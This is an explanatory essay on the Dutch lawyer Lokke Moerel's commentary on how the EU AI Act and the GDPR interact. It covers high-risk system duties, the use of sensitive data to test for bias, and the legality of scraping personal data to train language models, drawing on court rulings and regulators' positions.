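# Lokke Moerel on the EU AI Act and Data Protection Law

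## Lokke Moerel and the two European laws

Lokke Moerel is a Dutch lawyer, professor of global ICT law at Tilburg University and senior of counsel at the law firm Morrison Foerster. She has written for more than a decade about how European law should govern the use of personal data, and since 2024 much of that writing has concerned language models. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to the use of personal data since 25 May 2018. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and imposes duties on those who build and use AI systems, with stricter duties for riskier systems. A company that trains a language model on web pages, or screens job applicants with software, will usually have to comply with both. Moerel writes about what compliance requires and, more critically, about where she thinks regulators have misread the GDPR.

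Moerel came to the subject through practice. According to her Tilburg University profile, she began as an intellectual-property lawyer at the Dutch firm De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek, acting for IBM, Philips and Intel, and joined Morrison Foerster in January 2015. Since 2004 she has headed a working group of chief privacy officers from European multinationals. The group wrote a set of binding corporate rules, an internal code that allows a multinational to send personal data to its own offices outside the EU once regulators approve the code. At Tilburg she is co-director of AI & Law, a professional course she helped develop in 2014, according to the conference biography *Lokke Moerel*. She teaches algorithmic accountability there, which covers how an organisation can explain and answer for what its algorithms do.

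Moerel also advises companies subject to both laws. Multinationals turn to her for help with regulatory investigations, according to internetforum.eu's *Speaker profile*, and both technology companies and regulators seek her advice, according to CPDP's *Lokke Moerel*, a speaker page for a privacy conference. When she argues that a data protection authority has demanded too much of the makers of language models, she is arguing for a result that would benefit firms like her clients. That is a reason to check her reasoning closely, but it does not make the reasoning wrong, and some of her proposals would burden companies. In 2020, for instance, she proposed extending the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to decisions in which a human reviews an algorithm's output, which the rule largely does not cover at present.

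### The GDPR in brief

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable living person and nearly everything an organisation might do with it, from collection to deletion. PANELFIT's *Understanding Data Protection* (2022) describes the underlying problem as the power an organisation gains over people by processing information about them, and says data protection law exists to limit that power.

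Most of the duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data. A processor, such as a payroll bureau, handles data on a controller's instructions and has lighter duties. A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 before it does anything with personal data. Consent is the best known. Four others cover processing necessary for a contract, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life or a public task. The sixth is legitimate interest, and the dispute about AI training is largely about this basis. A controller relying on it must have a legitimate aim, need the processing to achieve that aim, and be able to show that the interests of the people concerned do not override that aim. It does not have to ask those people first, though they can object afterwards.

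Article 9 adds a requirement for special-category data, which includes data on health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A controller may not use such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having plainly made the data public. Legitimate interest is not an exception. This is a problem for people who collect text from the web in bulk, because they cannot know in advance which pages mention somebody's illness.

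Individuals, whom the GDPR calls data subjects, have rights against the controller. They can ask to see their data, have errors corrected, have data deleted in certain cases, and object to processing on grounds relating to their own situation. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). They can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

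### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act is modelled on a different branch of EU law, the product-safety regime, as Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026). Under that regime, the manufacturer of a lift or a toy must establish before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. Technical standards supply the details, the manufacturer affixes the CE mark, and public authorities can later pull an unsafe product from the market. High-risk AI systems now go through much the same sequence. The duties therefore apply whether or not a system processes personal data, and before anyone has suffered harm or complained.

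A company's duties depend on the level of risk, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels. Practices at the top level, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk uses are lawful under strict conditions, and the Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs for recruiters. The third level carries only transparency duties. BCLP's *A GDPR for AI* (2023) gives the example of chatbot users, who must be aware that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, carries minimal risk, and Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes that tier as largely unregulated.

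An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, and the timetable depends on which one applies. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The second is through Annex I, which lists existing EU product-safety laws. A system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of such a product.

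Tiers based on use are poorly suited to models that have no single use, such as those behind ChatGPT, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, in two layers. Every provider of such a model must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* (2023), written when negotiators agreed the scheme, lists further duties for providers of the most powerful models, who must also evaluate them, test them against attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In the final text, a model is presumed to belong to the upper layer if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see this approach as a turn from reactive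 to proactive regulation, but leave open whether anyone can enforce it.

Most duties under the Act fall on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is an organisation or professional that uses a system under its own authority. Importers, distributors and product manufacturers have their own roles, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) helps companies identify which apply to them. These roles do not match those of the GDPR, so each company has to work out its position under both laws. If an employer buys CV-sorting software, the vendor is the provider under the Act and the employer is the deployer. Under the GDPR, the employer is the controller for the applicants' data and the vendor may be only a processor, but the vendor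 may also be a controller for any personal data it used to train the software.

### From the 2021 proposal to the current timetable

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, more than a year and a half before the launch of ChatGPT, and its proposal had no specific rules for generative AI. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each added some. In the final talks, the German and French governments opposed any regulation of general-purpose models because they feared for their own developers. According to Morrison Foerster, the dispute put the whole Act at risk. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, according to Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023). They agreed on a set of principles, and the text was still to be drafted. The member states' representatives backed the compromise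 text on 2 February 2024, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Parliament adopted it on 13 March, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May.

Lawmakers changed the timetable before the high-risk rules began to apply. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the part on AI, the AI Omnibus, became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for the uses in Annex III would have started six days later. A separate proposal in the package, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR.

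| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

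The original dates come from Article 113 of the Act. The Commission's overview confirms the months for both sets of prohibitions, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the exact day for the new ban. The two high-risk dates come from *brAInfood* (2026), a guide from the Flemish knowledge centre Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij.

Besides postponing deadlines, the AI Omnibus changed some of the rules. According to Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. They may also now use special-category data to detect and reduce bias in any AI system or model, not just high-risk systems, if the use is strictly necessary and they apply suitable safeguards.

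### Moerel's writing and talks

Moerel appears to have published no signed comment on the 2021 proposal. Her traceable commentary on the AI Act begins with a talk on 23 October 2024, almost three months after the Act entered into force. Morrison Foerster had been briefing clients on the negotiations before then, but those briefings stand here as the firm's views. Her signed work on data protection goes back much further:

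- 2012: *Binding Corporate Rules*, a book on how multinationals regulate their own transfers of data.
- 2014: *Big Data Protection*, her inaugural lecture at Tilburg, on the draft of what became the GDPR.
- May 2016: *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (2016), by Moerel and Prins, a 98-page proposal for a new data protection framework.
- 2018: an article on bias in algorithms.
- May 2020: *EU Data Protection Laws Are Not Fit For Purpose* (2020), an opinion piece, signed alone.
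- 2020: *Commoditization of Data is the Problem, Not the Solution*, by Moerel and Lyon, against paying people for their data.
- 2020: *Reflections on Digital Sovereignty*, with Paul Timmers, for a Dutch constitutional law conference.
- 2024: "Using special categories of data for training LLMs: never allowed?", the first of four articles on language models for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).
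- September 2024: the second article, with Marijn Storm, on whether chatbot users are controllers, which Morrison Foerster (2024) summarises.
- 23 October 2024: a talk on global AI governance "in the wake of the EU AI Act", which Tilburg University's *C5's A.I. Europe virtual webinar* (2024) records.
- 30 October 2024: the third article, *Do LLMs 'store' personal data* (2024), by Moerel and Storm.
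- After October 2024: the fourth article, *Why data subjects' rights to LLM training data are not relevant*, signed alone.
- Undated: an appearance at a C5 conference on AI Act practice for 2025, which Morrison Foerster announced.
- 12 May 2025: a panel on AI and compliance.

For the talks and the panel, the organisers published titles and short announcements, and these give no indication of what Moerel argued.

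### Material protection

In the fourth IAPP article, Moerel writes that the law should provide "material data protection" in place of rights that people "do not understand and will not exercise in the first place". She had argued this for years before giving it a name. "Material" here has its continental legal sense of substance as opposed to procedure. A safeguard is material if it protects people who do nothing. For example, a filter that strips phone numbers out of training data protects everyone, while a right to have one's number deleted protects only those who ask.

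Moerel developed the argument in 2016 with Corien Prins. In *Purpose or Interest*, a summary of their paper, she asks readers to imagine a phone app that tracks their movements and calls to predict whether they will catch flu, and then a similar app run by the World Health Organization. Both apps have the same purpose, but people are likely to feel very differently about them. Moerel concludes that what matters is whose interests the data serve, whereas EU law focuses mainly on the purpose of collection. She and Prins therefore proposed dropping purpose limitation (the rule that ties data to the purpose for which an organisation collected them) as a separate test, and no longer treating consent as a legal basis in its own right. A single legitimate-interest test would govern the data from collection to destruction.

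In the 2020 opinion piece, Moerel argues for protecting people without asking for their consent, because consent no longer means much. Privacy policies are too complex for most readers, and companies design their consent screens to get people to click "OK". She and Prins call the result "mechanical proceduralism", in which an organisation goes through notice and consent without asking whether its use of the data is legitimate. Moerel and Lyon compare this to misleading advertising, which nobody thinks a company could make acceptable by getting consumers to agree to it. A controller that relies on legitimate interest, by contrast, has to weigh the effects on people and take account of measures that reduce them.

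She extends the point to special-category data. The same fact can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another, so she thinks the law should drop its fixed list of sensitive types and look at how an organisation uses data. She would also delete Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, or rewrite it to cover AI-assisted decisions. The rule currently stops applying once a human meaningfully reviews the output, even though the reviewer may be relying on a wrong or biased result.

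The criticism of consent is hard to dispute, but the remedy is more open to objection, because the company that wants the data would do the balancing itself, and nobody would check its work until a regulator investigated. Moerel and Prins saw that this would depend on enforcement and included proposals to strengthen it. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is also a constitutional obstacle, because Article 8 requires "specified purposes", names consent as a basis for processing and guarantees access and correction. An amendment to the GDPR could not simply abolish these. A right that few people use can still protect many. The judgment Moerel relies on most in the IAPP article, *GC and Others v CNIL*, exists because four people asked Google to remove links about them and went to court when their requests failed. She would keep such requests for what a model produces but drop them for the data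 that went into it.

The AI Act is closer in design to material protection than the GDPR is, because a provider's duties do not depend on anyone exercising a right. Moerel does not develop this comparison in the IAPP article, which mentions the Act once, near the end. She points out that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, can require providers to disclose how they clean and filter their training data. She argues that because the AI Office has this power and data protection authorities can also demand information, giving up data subject rights over training data would leave no gap in protection, but this is true only if the authorities use those powers.

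## High-risk duties in the AI Act and their GDPR counterparts

A company that complies with the GDPR has already done part of the work that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. How much depends on its role under each law. Morrison Foerster compared the two laws in a briefing dated 15 December 2023, a week after the political agreement on the AI Act. The briefing lists no author, and nothing in it indicates that Moerel wrote it.

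The firm calls the Act a "top up" of the GDPR for personal data. It matches the Act's risk management duty with the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, data governance with the fair and lawful use of data, and human oversight with the limits on automated decisions. It concludes that controllers who train or use AI systems with personal data can "leverage their GDPR compliance efforts".

"Top up" is a fair description of the legal relationship. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR intact apart from two provisions of the Act. These are Article 4a, on data for detecting bias, and Article 59, on supervised test programmes known as sandboxes. A system that complies fully with the Act can therefore still breach the GDPR.

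### Risk management and the data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The controller must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting.

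Article 9 of the AI Act places a comparable duty on the provider. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against performance measures chosen beforehand. It must keep doing both for as long as the system is in use. According to Morrison Foerster's *Draft EU Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Proposes Fines of up to 6%* (2021), an alert on the Commission's proposal, the provider should first remove risks through design as far as possible, then mitigate those that remain.

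A privacy team's methods and staff are useful here, and Article 9 lets a provider combine this work with risk procedures under other EU laws. The physical safety risks, the performance testing and the range of situations are new, because a controller assesses its own processing while a provider has to consider every customer's use. The AI Act also helps with GDPR assessments. Article 26 requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when they prepare their data protection impact assessments, and those instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known risks. Buyers of AI software have often had to write such assessments without that information.

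### Data governance and lawful use

Data governance and lawful use are a weaker match. The GDPR determines whether a controller may use the data at all, while Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider to ensure that the data are good enough for the job. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's 2021 draft did not include that qualifier.

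A diagnostic model trained on a hospital's lawfully held records may still fail on young patients if most of the records come from elderly ones. The two laws can even conflict, because the GDPR's data minimisation principle limits a controller to the personal data it needs, while a provider who wants a representative dataset may have to seek out more data about small groups.

Providers can reuse their GDPR records mainly to document data provenance. Article 10 of the AI Act requires them to document where data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. A controller with good GDPR records can answer both questions, but will usually have to start from nothing on labelling methods, gaps in the data and possible biases. Deployers have a smaller duty to make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative.

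### Human oversight and automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A controller may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the controller relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human review and contest the decision.

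The AI Act's rules apply even when a human makes the final decision. The provider must build the system so that a person can interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This partly meets Moerel's complaint that Article 22 of the GDPR does not address cases where human reviewers rely on a wrong or biased result. But these duties cover only high-risk systems, and the Act gives the person affected no right to contest the decision.

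The Court of Justice has narrowed the gap between the GDPR and the AI Act through its interpretation of the GDPR. On 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A loan officer's signature therefore does not necessarily take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Companies that already have a working procedure for human review can reuse it under the AI Act, but only the provider can build the controls that make review possible.

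### What the final text changed

Morrison Foerster's *EU AI Act*, an alert from August 2023, reports that Parliament wanted users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. By December the firm expected this duty to cover public bodies and private providers of essential public services, naming hospitals, schools, banks and insurers as examples. Article 27, as adopted in 2024, covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary commercial bank therefore needs the assessment for its credit scoring but not for software that sorts its job applicants.

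The deployer must complete this fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The deployer has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect, what harm they may suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. If a data protection impact assessment already covers a point, the new assessment only has to complement it. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the Act) of the results, whereas a data protection impact assessment normally stays in the controller's files.

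Morrison Foerster also thought that the Act's right to an explanation might turn out broader than the GDPR's. It is broader in one respect, because Article 86 requires a deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision even if a human made the decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right. Someone refused a loan by software alone will therefore rely first on the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

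The 2024 Act keeps the maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but only for prohibited practices. Breaches of most high-risk duties carry up to €15 million or 3%. Misleading the authorities carries up to €7.5 million or 1%, rather than the 1.5% given in the briefing. The GDPR's maximum is 4%, but the fine for failing to carry out a data protection impact assessment is capped at €10 million or 2%. A provider who neglects risk management can therefore face a larger fine than a controller who skips its assessment, and unlawful use of personal data can draw a larger fine than either. The Act's list of fines omits Article 27, which leaves any penalty for a missing fundamental rights impact assessment to national law.

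### How much GDPR work carries over

The firm's claim about reuse holds best for a company that uses personal data to build a system for itself, because that company is provider, deployer and controller at once. When a vendor and a customer split these roles, the vendor has most of the duties under the Act, but the customer has most of the relevant GDPR paperwork.

The Act also applies to systems that don't use personal data, as Morrison Foerster itself points out, and to providers who are not controllers, which further limits reuse. For example, software that regulates pressure in a city's water network can be high-risk as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but if its developer trained it on sensor readings, there may be no impact assessment to build on. Much of a provider's work also has no close GDPR counterpart. The firm's 2021 alert lists technical documentation, a quality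 management system, a conformity assessment, the CE mark and registration in an EU database. Most of this will be familiar to medical device makers but probably not to privacy departments.

Overlap between the two laws can itself be a burden. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for the European Parliament's industry committee in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*. They found that the two impact assessments often apply to the same case but differ in scope, supervision and procedure, which creates duplication and uncertainty. They also call the transparency and logging duties redundant across the two laws. They argue that each duty can be justified on its own, but that together the duties delay products and weigh more on small firms than on multinationals with large compliance departments. They recommend joint guidance from regulators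 and mutual recognition of the assessments in the short term, then light amendments, and eventually consolidation of EU digital law.

A company can copy text from one assessment into another, but it may still have to satisfy two authorities with different expectations.

The AI Omnibus addressed a different source of compliance costs, which lawmakers describe in recital 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They attribute the heavier-than-expected burden to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time. Experience with the GDPR cannot make up for a missing standard. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where a product-safety law listed in Section A of Annex I gives equivalent protection, but the GDPR is not on that list. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues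 that the EU merely gained time.

### An illustration: a bank buys a credit-scoring system

Suppose a software company trains a credit-scoring system on old loan records from several lenders. It sells the system to a bank and runs it on the company's own servers. Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list. The main duties would be divided as follows.

| | Software company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
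| AI Act | As provider: manage risks, check the training data, build in human oversight, write instructions, assess conformity, register the system | As deployer: follow the instructions, assign trained reviewers, monitor the system, keep logs, inform applicants, assess the impact on fundamental rights, explain decisions |
| GDPR | As controller for the old loan records: have a legal basis, inform people, probably carry out an impact assessment. As processor for the bank's applicants: follow the bank's instructions and keep the data secure | As controller for its applicants' data: have a legal basis, carry out an impact assessment, inform applicants, respect Article 22, answer requests |

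The GDPR duties apply today, while those for high-risk uses such as this one start in December 2027.

The bank can reuse a good deal of its data protection impact assessment, which should already identify the applicants, the purpose of the scoring and the main risks to individuals. It would have to add the oversight arrangements, the effects on groups and a plan for failures. It depends on the software company's instructions for facts about the model itself. The software company can reuse its assessment of the old loan records but can use little of the bank's paperwork.

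If the bank put its own name on the system or substantially modified it, the bank would become a provider and take on a provider's duties as well. If its loan officers followed the score in nearly every case, the decisions would probably fall under Article 22 because of the SCHUFA judgment, even if the bank's procedures required human review.

None of this paperwork would show whether the system refuses reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from other groups. Checking this requires data on the borrowers' ethnicity, which the GDPR generally forbids collecting.

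### Moerel's argument for collecting group data

Moerel addressed this problem in a 2018 opinion piece for the IAPP, *Algorithms can reduce discrimination but only with proper data*. She argues that algorithms discriminate because they learn from records of past discrimination. If the police stop members of a minority more often, more people in that minority will have convictions, and a system trained on convictions will give the minority higher risk scores.

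Moerel thinks the usual remedy for bias, removing race, gender or religion from the training data, does not work. She gives the example of Dutch primary schools, where more than 75% of teachers are women. A system trained on past hiring would learn to prefer female candidates. If a school removed gender from the CVs, the system would find other details that correlate with gender (proxies), such as typically female hobbies.

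Her alternative is to record group membership, measure whether the groups fare differently, and then correct the system through "adversarial training". Usually, this means that a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. She also describes a simpler correction at LinkedIn, which ranked qualified men and women separately and then combined the lists, so that the top five of each appeared together.

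van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, reaches much the same conclusion about proxies. His example is a student-finance agency that looks for fraud using a student's type of education, age and distance from the parental home. None of these reveals ethnicity on its face. To test them, the agency would have to collect students' ethnicity and see whether the three factors, alone or combined, predict it. Van Bekkum does allow that an audit without sensitive data is sometimes enough, for instance to see whether migrants in general fare worse. Moerel's claim that collecting such data is the "only way" is therefore a little too strong, although it holds for discrimination against a specific ethnic group.

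Her examples also blur the legal distinction between ethnicity, which is special-category data, and gender and age, which are not. Article 9 of the GDPR would therefore not have stopped LinkedIn from recording gender. Van Bekkum notes that organisations often cannot obtain valid consent to use special-category data, and he knew of no national law in Europe that made an exception for correcting bias.

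### Article 10(5) and its extension in 2026

The AI Act created such an exception. Article 10(5) of the 2024 text allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data technically and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation.
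- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed these data and why others would not do.

The AI Act's narrow exception to the special regime for sensitive data closely resembles Moerel's proposal. In 2018 she called using race data to combat discrimination a "non-sensitive use", provided that strict safeguards prevented its use for other purposes. But she would have dropped the special regime altogether, while the Act keeps it.

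In 2024 the exception was very narrow. It did not apply to deployers, and in van Bekkum's reading it covered only bias in the datasets used for development, not bias from using a system in a new setting. He gives the example of a Dutch dating app developer that the national human rights institute had told to correct a biased algorithm. The developer could not use the exception because dating apps are not on the high-risk list.

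The AI Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to all systems and to deployers. Lawmakers reasoned in recital 9 that deployers can also cause bias, and that tools outside the high-risk list, such as software that assesses applications for public permits, can also do harm. They kept the existing safeguards and made the exception available before the high-risk duties begin, so that providers can test their systems in advance. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Commission had wanted to replace strict necessity with plain necessity, but Parliament and the Council restored the stricter test.

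Under the 2024 text, only the software company in the example could have used the exception, and it could not have received ethnicity data from the bank. Now the bank can run the test itself. It still has to get the data, and the exception does not require applicants to provide it. Because the bank must delete the data after correcting the bias, it may have to collect the data again for the next test.

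### The surveillance objection

Some researchers think lawmakers should restrict this kind of collection. In *Beyond Debiasing*, a report for the digital-rights network EDRi, Balayn and Gürses (2021) call for hard limits on access to sensitive data for audits and debiasing, and warn against increasing surveillance of minorities in the name of debiasing. A file showing who belongs to a minority is useful to anyone who later wants to target that minority. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* also argues that collecting more data for fairness can create or worsen harm to marginalised people.

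Moerel anticipated part of this. She replies that recruiters can already see a candidate's age, gender and often ethnic background, and can discriminate without leaving any record. She also defends recording ethnicity in connection with crime, which is taboo in the Netherlands because of the risk of political abuse. Her example is a Dutch agency that arranges alternative punishments so that young offenders avoid a criminal record. Without ethnic data, nobody would notice that young people of Moroccan origin rarely benefit from this scheme. She attributes their low participation to a culture of shame that makes it hard to plead guilty, as the scheme requires.

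The example shows a real benefit, but she asserts without support that it outweighs the risk of abuse, and a leaked or repurposed register could do the most damage in criminal justice. The Act's conditions are a better answer than hers because data a company has deleted cannot be misused later, though they protect people only if companies follow them.

Balayn and Gürses also object that debiasing leaves the service provider to decide what counts as discrimination, a problem that no safeguard on the data can solve. Different measures of fairness conflict. If repayment rates differ between two groups, for example, a lender generally cannot produce scores that mean the same for both groups and are wrong equally often in both. Under Article 4a, the company will usually choose which measure to use. Balayn and Gürses want independent audits for this reason. Read literally, however, the condition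 that no other party may access the data would keep an outside auditor from seeing the data needed to check that choice.

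## Using personal data to train language models

The exception for bias testing covers sensitive data that a company collects deliberately and then deletes. But providers of language models copy billions of web pages, and some of those pages mention people's illnesses, religions and criminal convictions, whether or not the providers want that information.

### Legal bases for web scraping

Scraping, the automated copying of web pages, is processing under the GDPR whenever the pages contain personal data, so a model provider needs one of the six legal bases to do it. The provider has no contract with the people mentioned, no law requires it to train a model, and training is not necessary to protect anyone's life. A private company is not usually performing a public task either. The provider cannot ask for consent because it does not know whom the pages mention until it has copied them, and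 it could not contact most of those people anyway. According to Moerel and Storm's *Using special categories of data for training LLMs* (2024), only legitimate interest remains.

Legitimate interest does not lift Article 9's ban on processing special-category data, and Article 10 separately restricts data on criminal convictions. The only Article 9 exceptions that come close to fitting are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". The Court of Justice reads the second exception narrowly. *The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data* (Korff, 2024) analyses a 2023 case about Meta, in which the Court held that social network users meet the test only if they have explicitly chosen to let an unlimited number of people see the data. The exception would therefore not cover a minister's illness revealed by a newspaper. The Court also held that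 a whole dataset collected in bulk counts as sensitive if it contains even one sensitive item that the controller could not separate out during collection.

### The regulators' positions in 2024

The EDPB set up its ChatGPT Taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate national investigations of OpenAI. In its May 2024 report, the Taskforce accepted that a provider might be able to rely on legitimate interest for scraping if it had suitable safeguards. The provider should define precisely what it collects and exclude certain sources, such as public social media profiles. According to a passage reproduced in 5 Essex's *The Data Brief*, it should also delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training. The Taskforce was stricter on special-category and criminal data, which providers should either not collect or delete immediately after collection.

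The report contained only what the national authorities could agree on, and it did not bind them. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, considered scraping almost always unlawful, partly because it did not accept a purely commercial interest as legitimate. The Court of Justice rejected that view of commercial interests in October 2024, in a case about the Dutch tennis association. The authority would allow scraping of special-category data only with explicit consent or where the person had manifestly made the data public. It consulted the public on how generative AI could comply with the GDPR in *GDPR preconditions for generative AI* (2025).

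### Moerel and Storm's reply

Moerel and Storm accept most of these safeguards but not the ban on special-category data. They argue that without personal data about public figures, a chatbot could not say who is king of the Netherlands. Information about such people routinely covers their politics, religion, health or criminal cases, and it often reaches the web through journalists, who have their own exemption from the GDPR. In their view, if Articles 9 and 10 applied in full to model providers, providers would have to remove every name, which would amount to a ban on language models.

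They find a solution in *GC and Others v CNIL*, the 2019 judgment on four people's requests that Google remove links. One disputed link led to an article mentioning a man's former role in the Church of Scientology, and another led to reports of a man's conviction for sexual assaults on children. The Court had already held in *Google Spain* that a search engine cannot use the exemption for journalism, so no exception seemed to apply to Google. The four argued that the ban applied to Google in full, while Google argued that it did not apply because Google merely linked to what others had published.

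The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, rejected both positions. Taken literally, the ban would force a search engine to check every page before showing a link to it, which he thought "neither possible nor desirable". A search engine acts only after someone else has published the page, so he reasoned that the ban should cover only the link the search engine adds.

The Court agreed. A search engine is responsible for displaying a link in the results for a person's name, because this can seriously affect that person's privacy. But it doesn't have to check for an exception until the person makes a request. It may then keep the link on grounds of substantial public interest, under Article 9(2)(g), if the public's freedom of information requires it.

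Moerel and Storm apply the same steps to model providers. A provider did not publish the original pages either, but it adds the chance that the data will appear in an answer. The ban should therefore apply when someone asks the provider to remove such an answer. The provider must then block the answer or show that an exception covers it.

### Search engines and models compared

The comparison with search engines is persuasive in that the Court refused to read Article 9 in a way that would have made a useful service impossible. It is weaker in that a search result leads to a page that the reader can check and that the person concerned can ask the publisher to correct, while a model composes its own text. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) found that chatbots correctly named Adrian Lobsiger as head of the Swiss data protection authority but falsely described him as a former public prosecutor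 and judge in the canton of Appenzell Ausserrhoden. A person in his position may have no publisher to ask for a correction, because the error may not appear on any web page.

Accuracy also mattered to the Court in *GC and Others*, which required search engines, on request, to put links about the current state of a criminal case first in their results. A model provider cannot do the same because a language model does not produce its answers from a list of links that can be reordered.

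Personal data is also harder to remove from a language model than from search results. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) write in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that most language models memorise some of their training data, and that even a small amount of memorised personal data will typically bring a model within data protection law. A search engine also keeps copies of pages, but it can remove a link from the results for a name. If a language model's provider blocks one answer, the information stays in the model, and a differently worded question may still bring it out.

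Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, reaches the opposite conclusion to Moerel and Storm, although he was commenting on EDPB guidelines and not on their article. He argues that collection is itself processing, so a provider that filters out sensitive data immediately after scraping has already processed them. His view is stricter than the Taskforce's, which allowed providers to delete such data after collection. Korff also thinks that a person's openness about sensitive information gives providers little freedom to use it. The Court held in October 2024 that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems may have made his sexual orientation public by mentioning it at a panel discussion in Vienna, but that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about it.

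The wording of Article 9 supports Korff. However, his point about collection would also apply to a search engine, which copies pages in bulk before anyone searches for a name, and the Court did not accept that result. A better objection concerns necessity. Nobody can run a general search engine without indexing pages about people, but model providers have other sources of text, such as licensed archives, so banning indiscriminate scraping would not necessarily ban language models.

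### The Cologne ruling on Meta

A German court has since accepted an argument much like Moerel and Storm's. The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused on 23 May 2025. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, it held that people who post about their own health or politics in a public account have manifestly made that information public. Posts also mention other people, who have not made that choice. The court thought that the ban in Article 9 applies to their data only after "activation", meaning that the person asks for the data to be removed from the post or the training set.

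The ruling gives Moerel and Storm only limited support. The court decided in urgent proceedings, was unsure about activation, and said it would refer the question to the Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial. The case also concerned Meta's own platforms rather than pages scraped from elsewhere, and on those platforms Meta could notify users and offer them an objection form. The judges gave Meta credit for breaking up names, phone numbers and similar details in the training data, but accepted that this was not anonymisation and that faces in photos remained visible. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable".

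### Public and non-public persons

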